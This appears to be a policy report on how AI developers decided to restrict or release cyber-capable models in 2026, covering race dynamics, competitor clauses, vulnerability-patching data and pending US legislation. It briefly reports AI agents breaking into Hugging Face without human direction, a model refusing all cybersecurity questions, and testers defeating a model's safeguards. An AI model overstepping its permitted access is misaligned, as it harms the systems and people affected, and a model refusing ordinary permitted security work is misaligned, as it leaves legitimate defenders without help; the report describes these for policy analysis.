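When everyone's capability is public, the leader knows exactly how much safety it can maintain and still stay ahead. It sets s equal to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so it takes full precautions when its lead is comfortable and cuts them when its lead is narrow. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the risks, so the danger is greatest when even the winner is weak. Having no capability information is safest throughout, but public information can be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low, as in the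 third row.

The model describes one race with one winner and one possible disaster. In cybersecurity, several companies release a series of AI models, harm can build up over many attacks, and a company that falls behind can catch up with its next release. Because of these differences, it would be too strong to conclude, as the model implies if taken literally, that AISI could make the world more dangerous by publishing scores that show two companies are level.

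The model is also about knowing rivals' capabilities, but knowing that a rival has good safeguards could have the opposite effect, by reassuring a careful company that its caution won't be wasted. Precautions don't always lose a company business, since a bank may prefer a supplier it trusts.

Competition hasn't eliminated precautions either. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that stronger security for its research had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It accepted this delay while other companies were close behind, though it might have slowed down even more without competitors.

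### The competitor clauses

A competitor clause in a safety framework lets a developer relax its requirements because of what rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a detailed one. If another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical ability "without instituting comparable safeguards", and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires in that capability area.

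OpenAI may do this only if it judges that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to show that they are. The last condition is meant "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Fortune (2025) reported that the idea drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

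A rival's release can also influence OpenAI outside the competitor clause. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. If a rival's model raised that baseline, the group could accept safeguards that it would otherwise have rejected. Because this is part of the group's ordinary judgement, OpenAI wouldn't have to make the public acknowledgement that the competitor clause requires, and outsiders might not find out why the safeguards were accepted.

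Google DeepMind's condition is looser. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, and left open whether the company would adopt them if others did not. This condition could apply if a rival failed to adopt similar protections, even if that rival released nothing dangerous.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In an appendix on competitors, it promises to follow the recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too.

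The difference matters most when companies don't know what their rivals are doing. If OpenAI can't confirm that a rival has weak safeguards, the competitor clause doesn't apply and OpenAI's own requirements stay in force. Anthropic's stricter commitments, however, don't take effect if it can't be confident that its rivals are careful.

Stelling and colleagues warn that companies could weaken their standards together over time if they measure risk relative to competitors. A fixed limit on acceptable risk would make this weakening easier to see, because outsiders could compare each new policy with the same number.

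In August, OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework, in which it may change its clause. The safety posts it listed from 7 October to 9 November did not include a new version of the framework.

### Anthropic's changed pause pledge

Until February 2026 Anthropic made a much firmer promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up.

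Anthropic removed that pledge in a policy update on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls the update the policy's most significant yet. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it believed it wasn't ahead of its competitors. According to Semafor, one executive said it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

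Anthropic's old pledge was less absolute than it sounded, because the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. But in July, five months after loosening the pledge, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, with one company pausing while less careful ones moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". It had therefore acted on a forecast, whereas OpenAI's clause requires a confirmed event.

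Anthropic's change could also affect trust in other companies' promises. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every lab's safety promises worthless. Trust matters particularly for conditional promises, because a company that promises to be careful as long as its rivals are has to believe what they tell it or have some way to check.

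The change had little visible effect on Anthropic's caution about hacking. Six weeks later the company restricted Claude Mythos Preview, although its policy did not require it to.

### How one release could loosen another company's rules

Nobody has shown publicly that a competitor clause has led a company to weaken its safeguards. OpenAI defended the releases of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra mainly by describing its own protections. But the clauses could together leave everyone less protected.

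Suppose Alder releases its model with safeguards that prevent half of the added harm, which leaves $400 million a year. Birch has a clause like OpenAI's and safeguards that prevent 95%. It confirms that Alder's safeguards are much weaker and lowers its own to 60%, perhaps because customers dislike the refusals. Criminals were already using Alder's model, so total harm hardly changes. Birch has met all of OpenAI's conditions once it announces the change and shows that it is still more careful than Alder.

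A third developer, Cedar, has a policy like Anthropic's and had promised to meet a stricter industry standard if Alder and Birch did. They don't, so Cedar also releases its model with 60% protection.

A year later, Alder improves its safeguards and prevents 90% of the harm. If Birch and Cedar still prevented 95%, total harm would fall to about $80 million. Instead, criminals move to Birch's or Cedar's model, and the harm is $320 million. Each relaxation looked harmless at the time because a weaker model was already available, but it led to more harm once the weakest developer improved. OpenAI's clause has no rule for when the company must restore its safeguards after a rival improves its own.

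The clause requires Birch to remain more protective than Alder, so Birch can't go below Alder's original 50%. This prevents two companies with the clause from repeatedly undercutting each other. But the clause also lets the least careful company determine how far the others may lower their protection.

Birch would also struggle to confirm its suspicion in practice, because companies publish little about how often their safeguards fail. It is also hard to judge whether two companies' safeguards are "comparable". OpenAI counts careful selection of users as a safeguard, so a company that gives an unfiltered model only to vetted customers might be as well protected as one that sells a filtered model to everyone.

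### The case against holding back alone

Anthropic argues, in defence of its changed pledge, that a careful company might make things worse by stopping. The others would carry on, and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that stopped could no longer do safety research on the best models or influence how others use them. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

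This argument applies much better to a pause in training than to a restriction on release. A company can withhold a model from the public and still study it, use it to build the next one and give defenders access to it, as Anthropic did in spring 2026. It loses sales, and a long restriction might eventually leave it without the money to compete, but it doesn't immediately give up its technical position.

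The argument also depends on the company being more careful than the ones that would overtake it. Every developer can believe this about itself. If they all do, none of them pauses, and each can blame the others. The argument is also doubtful because, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a team usually increases the danger, even though that team wants to avoid a disaster. By staying in the race, a careful company may push the others to go faster.

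If companies pause only when they have a lead, a close race may leave none of them confident enough of being ahead to pause. In the race model, the leader also takes the fewest precautions when the race is close.

Still, the argument has some force. If a less careful company is sure to release an equivalent model next month, a developer that holds back delays the threat by only a month. That may be enough time for maintainers to repair the worst flaws, which would make the delay worthwhile. If they can't repair much in that time, the developer gives up all the benefits of an earlier release and protects few people. A developer that uses this argument should be able to say when it expects rivals to catch up and what defenders could do before then.

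### What developers could do without a new law

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who want to do what is best for everyone should become less willing to act alone, or to block others alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They suggest that people share their reasoning, adjust their own estimates or defer to the group.

A developer can adjust its estimate without consulting the others by asking how much the release would be worth if its estimate were the most optimistic. In one version of the model, the true values of possible releases are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Each developer should then release only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two developers, or above 1 when there are four. The threshold of 1 cuts the chance that any of the four makes a release worth −1 from about 50% to 9%. A release worth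 +1 would still happen 94% of the time.

Real developers don't have a scale like this, but they could apply the same idea by asking for stronger evidence when more rivals have similar models. They could also treat a rival's decision to hold back its model as evidence about their own.

Deferring to the group could mean holding a vote, or imagining how one would turn out. In the spring disagreement, a vote between only Anthropic and OpenAI would have tied. A wider vote would require deciding who belongs in it. Including only companies that can release such a model would leave out any company that decided not to build one because of the danger, as well as the hospitals and banks that would suffer the attacks. Bostrom and colleagues also question whether to include a member who intends to ignore the result.

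In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where attendees agreed on guidelines for continuing. AI companies would find a similar pause harder, because they can lose customers with each week they wait.

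One objection to the principle is that people who defy the group are sometimes right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with the same access would probably have opposed it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successful rebels better than the harmful ones, and that a wider group might have supported Ellsberg. OpenAI could make a similar case, since it wanted to help small defenders whom Anthropic's arrangement left out. But the principle is meant for people acting for the common good, and it offers little protection against a company that mainly wants sales.

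Shared tests would help with some of the disagreement, especially if they covered safeguards as well as hacking ability. Anthropic's policy says developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment looks like, and suggests that independent bodies could judge all of them by high standards. If such a body measured how often each company's safeguards failed, OpenAI could check whether a rival's were comparable, and Anthropic could find out whether the condition for its stricter commitments had been met. Publishing those results would be less likely to speed up a race than publishing capability scores alone.

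Developers could also make agreements with each other, but competition law limits those agreements. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A deal between Anthropic and OpenAI to delay their next models, or to divide up the vetted customers, would reduce what buyers can get and could expose both companies to lawsuits. Showing that they meant to improve safety might not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had banned competitive bidding because it believed low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that the association could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. European Union law also restricts agreements between competitors, though it allows some whose benefits outweigh the harm.

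A shared technical standard is easier to defend under competition law, particularly if any developer can adopt it and each still chooses its own prices and release dates. Companies also have more freedom to exchange warnings about attacks. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore probably tell each other about a new jailbreak or agree on how to test for it. They would need much more careful legal advice before agreeing to keep their models off the market until they had fixed the jailbreak.

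## What have divergent release decisions done to security and competition?

Software makers fixed far more security flaws than usual in the months after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Both companies' programmes contributed, and so did models that anyone could already buy. The evidence about attacks is much more limited and doesn't link any particular attack to either company's decision. Many of the figures come from companies that sell AI models or security services.

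### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how Mythos Preview helped a defender. Mozilla used the model to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser and fixed them in version 150, released in April. It rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Ordinary actions such as visiting a web page could trigger the high-severity flaws. Including flaws found by other means, Mozilla fixed 423 in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

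Most of the 180 flaws would not, on their own, have let an attacker take over a computer. Firefox runs web pages inside a sandbox, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws. Mozilla generally doesn't build full exploits to test which flaws would work. Its logs also show the models repeatedly trying one kind of sandbox escape and failing because Mozilla had blocked it in an earlier redesign.

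It's hard to know how many of these flaws Mozilla would have found without restricted access to Mythos Preview. It built its search system with Claude Opus 4.6, which was already publicly available, and found serious flaws with that model too. The system assigned each job one file to search, had the model write a test to reproduce any suspected flaw, and removed duplicates. When Mozilla got Mythos Preview, it only had to swap models. Anthropic points out that Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 as it had in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, but Mozilla attributes the increase to better techniques as well as better models.

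Other organisations have published less detail, and they count different things.

| Work in 2026 | Flaws found | Flaws fixed | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 | Mozilla, which fixed them |
| Cloudflare, first month | 2,000, including 400 serious ones | Not stated | Anthropic |
| All Project Glasswing partners, first month | More than 10,000 serious ones | Not stated | Anthropic |
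| Anthropic's scans of open-source code, to 2 November | 37,966 candidates, 6,009 confirmed | 629 | Anthropic, with outside firms confirming flaws |
| OpenAI's Codex Security, March to June | Not stated | Over 70,000 marked by people, over 500,000 by software | OpenAI |
| Patch the Planet, at its launch in June | Hundreds of issues to review | 37 patches merged | OpenAI and its partner Trail of Bits |

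"Serious" here means high or critical severity. The partners' total of 10,000 is the hardest to check, because partners keep the details private until their users have had time to update. Anthropic's May progress report gave better evidence about open-source software. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, had examined 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated serious. About 91% were real, but only 62% were both real and serious. If the partners' total rested on the model's own ratings and the same share held, about 6,200 of the 10,000 would be both real and serious.

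Maintainers have fixed few of the open-source flaws so far. According to Anthropic's dashboard (2026), the company had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers by 2 November, and they had patched 629, or about 12%. In May the share was 14%, though that figure covered only serious flaws. Outside firms had confirmed thousands more that Anthropic had not yet reported, because checking and reporting take people's time. Anthropic's count of confirmed flaws includes those that somebody else had already reported and those that the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

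In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) checked an earlier version of these figures for VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws at the time, but its detailed ledger showed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious, while the maintainers called 51.3% serious. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier had complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

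OpenAI's much larger numbers don't show that its programme worked better, because Codex Security scans customers' own code, which companies can repair faster than volunteers can respond to a stranger's report. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) also doesn't say how severe the fixed findings were or how its software decides that a finding is fixed. Anthropic saw the same difference in patching. Customers of its Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with the generally available Opus 4.7, while open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

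The best independent evidence of an industry-wide change comes from Epoch AI, which counted the serious flaws that 21 large software organisations had added to the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The June total was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Better models almost certainly explain part of the rise, but Epoch AI says people may also have been searching harder for flaws. The count can't show whether restricted access or wide release had the larger effect, since both were under way by June.

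### Who had to wait?

Project Glasswing at first left out many organisations that depend on its partners' software. JPMorganChase was the only bank in the first group, according to S&P Global. In April, two sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads American civilian cyber defence, didn't have the model, although other government agencies were using it. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do.

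Banks on both sides of the Atlantic complained about lack of access. The vice chair of the US Federal Reserve said that "banks of all sizes" were concerned about it, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. The governor of the Bank of England called the lack of access very important, but added that "Mythos isn't the only model out there", CX Today's *Anthropic Opens Project Glasswing to 150 More Partners* reported. On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in some 15 countries to Project Glasswing. They included ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to CPO Magazine. A commentary by the think tank CEPA blames Europe's wait partly on American distrust of its allies and partly on Anthropic's fear of European fines, but Anthropic gave neither reason itself.

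OpenAI reached some of these organisations sooner. It gave nine large British banks access to GPT-5.5-Cyber while they still could not use Mythos Preview, according to National Technology News' *OpenAI opens cyber AI model to major UK banks*. By late June it also had access agreements with the governments or institutions of several countries, including Australia, France and Japan.

OpenAI's programme also has gaps, particularly for people who have no time to use a model. OpenAI cites research which found that, in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year. A better tool for finding flaws may only give such a team more repairs to make. Through Patch the Planet, OpenAI therefore pays security researchers to check the findings and help write the patches. One maintainer, quoted by Trail of Bits, said the researchers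 found nine new vulnerabilities in four days and sent better reports than anyone else had that year.

That's a good way to help maintainers, but it needs skilled people for every project. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported that just over 30 projects had joined, whereas Anthropic had sent reports to 680 projects by November. A small hospital gets little direct help from either approach. It has to wait for its suppliers to fix their products before it can install the updates.

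### Can anyone trace an attack to a looser release?

The available evidence doesn't trace any attack to OpenAI's decision to sell GPT-5.5. It also doesn't show that Anthropic's restriction prevented one.

Criminals used AI in 2026. *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends*, a report by Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, found that AI-enabled attacks became more visible in the first half of the year. Most of the activity it observed still added AI to existing methods, and fully autonomous attacks had not replaced them. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face was different because no criminal directed it.

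The data on exploited flaws also shows no sudden wave of attacks. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) identified 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help and confirmed that attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), about the same rate as for all flaws. Attackers had exploited only one of the 126 published flaws he linked to Anthropic. It was in Ghost, a program for running websites, and VulnCheck saw attackers use the flaw against its decoy servers. The attackers may have learned of it from the public notice, with no AI model involved.

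This data is reassuring about the flaws defenders disclosed, but it covers much less of what attackers did with AI, because criminals won't report the zero-days they find with GPT-5.5. The data also stops at the end of June, 68 days after GPT-5.5 went on sale. Among flaws that attackers exploited, the median time between publication and the first known exploitation was 80 days, so many attacks from that period may not have come to light yet.

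Investigators would need unusually good evidence to blame an attack on a model's release. They may learn from a victim's records which flaw the attacker used, but not which model, if any, wrote the exploit. OpenAI might be able to match the attack to an account, but investigators would still have to show that the attacker couldn't have managed it with GPT-5.4, Opus 4.7 or a free model. The same problem makes it hard to credit safeguards with preventing attacks.

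The clearest reported failure of access control involved Mythos Preview, the more tightly restricted model. In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that an unauthorised group had been using the model since its release. One member worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed where to find the model from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training company. The group reportedly hadn't used the model for attacks, but it still had access when Bloomberg published the story. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of access through a supplier's systems, but did not confirm the breach.

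If the report is right, the group had access for about two weeks despite Anthropic's monitoring. A stolen Mythos Preview login was also more useful to an attacker than an ordinary GPT-5.5 account, because it came without automatic blocking. Restricting a model reduces the number of people who can misuse it, but those who get in may face fewer obstacles.

### How much time did the restriction buy?

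OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That is a reasonable estimate of defenders' head start over a skilled attacker who could defeat GPT-5.5's safeguards, as AISI's testers did. The head start may have been longer for exploit-writing, where Mythos Preview was probably better than GPT-5.5.

The safeguards may have kept the ability scarce among less skilled criminals until an open-weight model caught up. AISI has estimated that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. If that lag applied to Mythos Preview, a downloadable equivalent would have arrived between early August and early November 2026. This projection is based on earlier models and doesn't show that any open-weight model had caught up by then. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June, it expected many other companies to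 have models of this class within six to twelve months.

Even a short head start can help an organisation that moves quickly. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and the company shipped its 271 fixes within weeks. But sixteen days is too short for the usual process. Anthropic wrote in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. That average probably left out slow cases that were still open, because Anthropic had been reporting these flaws for only a few months. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the patch. On this schedule, a flaw takes about 59 days from report to publication, not counting the time Anthropic needs to check it first.

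A head start of four to seven months should have been enough for many flaws to go through that process. But Anthropic's dashboard shows that by 2 November, almost seven months after the company announced the model, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported. Some of those reports were only days old, so the figure makes maintainers look slower than they were. It still suggests that even seven months was too short for much of the open-source software Anthropic scanned.

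The 629 patches protect only the people who install them, and Anthropic says it can't guarantee that many have. CISA now recommends installing the most urgent patches within three days. The median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell to 80 days, from 120 days in 2025. Attackers had exploited nearly a quarter of the flaws behind the 80-day figure on or before the day of publication.

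The restriction therefore gave useful time to large companies with security teams and automatic updates, but less to everyone else. Anthropic might have helped more by using less of that time to look for new flaws and more of it to help maintainers fix the ones it had already confirmed. It has moved in that direction by supporting an Open Source Security Foundation project that helps maintainers deal with reports.

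### Did caution cost Anthropic customers?

OpenAI gained some users from Anthropic's restriction. The British banks are the clearest case, and Japanese financial institutions also accepted an offer from OpenAI. But Japan's finance minister said they still expected to get Mythos, according to Cyber Daily, and Japanese banks were reportedly among the organisations Anthropic admitted in June. The Japanese institutions seem to have wanted both models, and an organisation worried about its security has little reason to look for flaws with only one. The American bank BNY tested restricted models from both companies, Axios reported in April, and Cisco and Cloudflare took part in both companies' programmes.

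OpenAI used the contrast to its advantage. In its June announcement, it wrote that such defensive abilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". It also began letting security companies build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into the products they sell, which could bring it customers that never deal with OpenAI directly. But it limited the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, released the same day, to verified defenders. Unlike the May preview, this version was more capable than the public GPT-5.5 as well as more permissive, scoring 39.5% on ExploitGym compared with about 26% for the public model.

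Anthropic's revenue can't show what the restriction cost, because too many other things affected it. The company sold Opus 4.7 throughout the period and earned money from coding and office work as well as security. Project Glasswing brought it attention that may have helped sell its other models. In June, the export-control order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's caution, and OpenAI announced its expanded programme during that shutdown.

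A developer's total revenue doesn't show whether withholding a model cost it money. Suppose a hypothetical developer, Alder, withholds its best model for nine weeks and its revenue rises by 20%. If revenue would have risen by 30% with the model on sale, the restriction was expensive. If Alder lacked the computers to serve more customers, the restriction may have cost nothing, and if the publicity brought in new business, Alder may even have gained revenue. Records of lost deals and idle computing capacity would be more useful, but only the company has them.

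Safeguards can also drive customers away. Homeland Security News Wire described criticism that Fable 5 refused to answer any question about cybersecurity and sent users to less capable models instead. If so, security teams were paying for Anthropic's best public model but getting a weaker one for their own work. According to Anthropic, the weaker models could still find many flaws. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the shutdown, and the article doesn't include a count of refused requests, so it's unclear how common the problem was or whether any customers switched to OpenAI.

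Anthropic also apologised on 11 June for silently limiting Fable 5's answers to users it suspected of trying to copy its technology. Those limits were meant to protect its business rather than prevent attacks, but a customer who gets a poor answer may not know which kind of limit caused it. Telling users when a safeguard has affected an answer makes mistakes easier to report, but it also shows attackers which requests to rephrase.

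The two companies' experience since the spring gives them a commercial reason, as well as a safety one, for the stricter rules they called for in November. A company that holds back a model under a common rule doesn't lose customers to a competitor that releases a similar one. Smaller developers may be less keen, because the cost of testing and audits takes a larger share of their revenue and they don't have both a public model and a restricted one to sell.

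## What would an external threshold have to specify?

To replace developers' own cyber thresholds with an external one, lawmakers would have to answer eight questions:

- What does the test measure?
- How much is too much?
- Do safeguards count?
- Who runs the test?
- How long may a review take?
- What happens if the reviewer is late?
- Who can appeal, and to whom?
- How does the rule change as models improve?

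The proposals before Congress in early December 2026 specify some of these points in detail and leave others for officials to decide. None had passed, and any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when a new Congress begins, will lapse.

### The main proposals

The American AI Security Act would make a review like the one under Executive Order 14409 mandatory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November, and it is now with two House committees. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it, and again before releasing a substantially changed version. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations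 before release, but they could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would rely on private verifiers instead. It went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The largest developers would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

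Trahan is now revising the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The July version would block states from imposing their own rules of this kind, while the new one would override only weaker state laws. Trahan published a summary of the new version on 19 November, but a week later Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill's text was still unpublished.

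The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Its three sponsors published an outline on 19 November and were still asking experts for comments. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". It also includes an "outside set of eyes" on companies' work, but doesn't specify who would do the reviewing.

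Anthropic has written a bill and shown it privately to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would let the government stop a model only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent, and would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to ask a federal judge for an order. On 5 November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the bill as an early, private draft.

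OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). The blueprint is a policy proposal, not a bill.

The strictest design is a licence. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would require AI companies to hold a public charter and high-risk systems to get federal approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes it as a framework not yet introduced as a bill.

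Other proposals would act later or are less complete. The AI Kill Switch Act, which has been in a House committee since July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate leaders were negotiating a power to block releases, with companies able to challenge a block in court. The Senate leaders had published no text and disagreed about who should run the tests.

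The three proposals with the most detailed terms differ most in whether a release has to wait.

| | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the model | The NSA | A licensed verifier that the developer hires | A registered evaluator that the developer may pay |
| What can stop a release | NSA recommendations that the developer hasn't carried out | An emergency order over an imminent catastrophic risk | A court order over an imminent catastrophic risk |
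| Wait before release | 30 days, or 60 with an extension | None, since assessment is continuous | None, since evaluations are periodic |
| If the examiner is late | The developer may release | The model may already be on sale | The model may already be on sale |

### What to measure

Lawmakers often use training compute to decide which models a rule covers, because it is easy to measure. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would also use a compute threshold, and would send models above it to the Department of Energy for mandatory tests.

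De Mooy argues that compute is a useful screen but a poor definition of risk. A developer can stay just below a compute limit, use more efficient methods, or add new abilities through later training that uses little compute. The FRONTIER Act counts the compute used in later training, but that doesn't help much if a small amount can add a lot of ability.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests using compute to pick out models for a closer look, then comparing each one with a reference model. A shared reference would have been useful in spring 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each compared their new model with their own previous one. The regulator would need to keep the same reference for some time. Otherwise, a developer could reach any level of ability in small steps, as long as each model was only slightly better than the last.

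The Forum also offers a common vocabulary. Its members' thresholds mostly concern two model abilities: helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and carrying out whole attacks without a human. A regulator could require every developer to report on both, though it would still have to define how much help counts as "significant".

Using the industry's vocabulary may seem to let large developers shape their own rules. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) made that objection in May to a federal review that companies would help design. In July the administration was reportedly considering a watchdog modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

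Officials need information that companies have about their models, but companies can supply definitions and evidence without choosing the level of acceptable risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks after inviting public comment, so hospitals and small developers could object too. Developers would still choose the thresholds inside those frameworks, which would leave them a lot of influence.

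### Where to draw the line

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft use nearly the same casualty and damage figures as California's SB 53. But the July text of the FRONTIER Act covers more kinds of hacking. It includes help that isn't publicly available with developing or releasing a "cyber weapon", even when a human directs the attack. It could therefore cover the criminal's use of the invented model Rowan to shut down a hospital chain, which California's definition probably doesn't. The bill doesn't define "cyber weapon", so a court might have to decide whether an ordinary exploit is one.

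The bill also makes it harder for a developer to excuse its model by pointing to a competitor's. Its exemption for public information applies only if people can get substantially similar information from a source other than an AI model.

These figures describe the harm that lawmakers want to prevent, but a tester also needs to know what score on a hacking test is too high. Officials could publish that limit without publishing the tests, as they have long done in the export controls on encryption and computing hardware that De Mooy cites. They could name the AI abilities that trigger a review and keep the exact tasks secret.

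Unlike the length of an encryption key, a hacking score varies from one set of runs to the next. Suppose a model crosses the threshold if it completes a secret cyber range in at least 5 of 20 runs. Two models that each have a true success rate of 30% would get different results about 36% of the time, with one crossing the threshold and the other not. With 100 runs and a threshold of 25 successes, this would still happen about 20% of the time.

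A regulator could reduce this problem by treating scores just below the threshold as if they were above it. It should also publish the token budget, the number of runs and the rule for counting successes, because these affect the result and publishing them would not reveal the test's contents.

Developers already rely on hacking tests when they decide what to release. Opponents of an external threshold say these tests are too immature to put into law, but leaving the decision to developers doesn't solve that problem. The tests' immaturity is a better argument against automatic bans than against an external threshold. A high score could instead lead to a closer examination by people who can also look at the safeguards.

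### Whether safeguards count

A rule based only on ability is simpler to apply, but it treats a model with excellent filters like one with none. It also gives developers little reason to improve their filters. If the rule also counts safeguards, the examiner needs access to company records and permission to attack the safeguards.

The American AI Security Act partly combines the two approaches. The NSA would look for dangerous abilities, but it would also receive the developer's safety tests and release plans, so it could recommend stronger filters or fewer users instead of opposing the release.

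The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives more weight to safeguards. Verifiers would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That judgment depends on capability, harm and the value of release. But the bill sets no upper limit on the risk, so a model with enormous expected benefits could pass despite a substantial chance of disaster, even if the people at risk were not the ones who would benefit.

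### Who should run the tests?

Government reviewers need skills that are scarce outside the AI companies. Hatheway writes that most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier models work for the developers, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. But Britain's AISI tested both spring models, which shows that a government body can do this work. Gottheimer thinks outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers.

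The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a partial solution to the shortage, in which federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, would assess models under Executive Order 14409. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff. Their government agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money.

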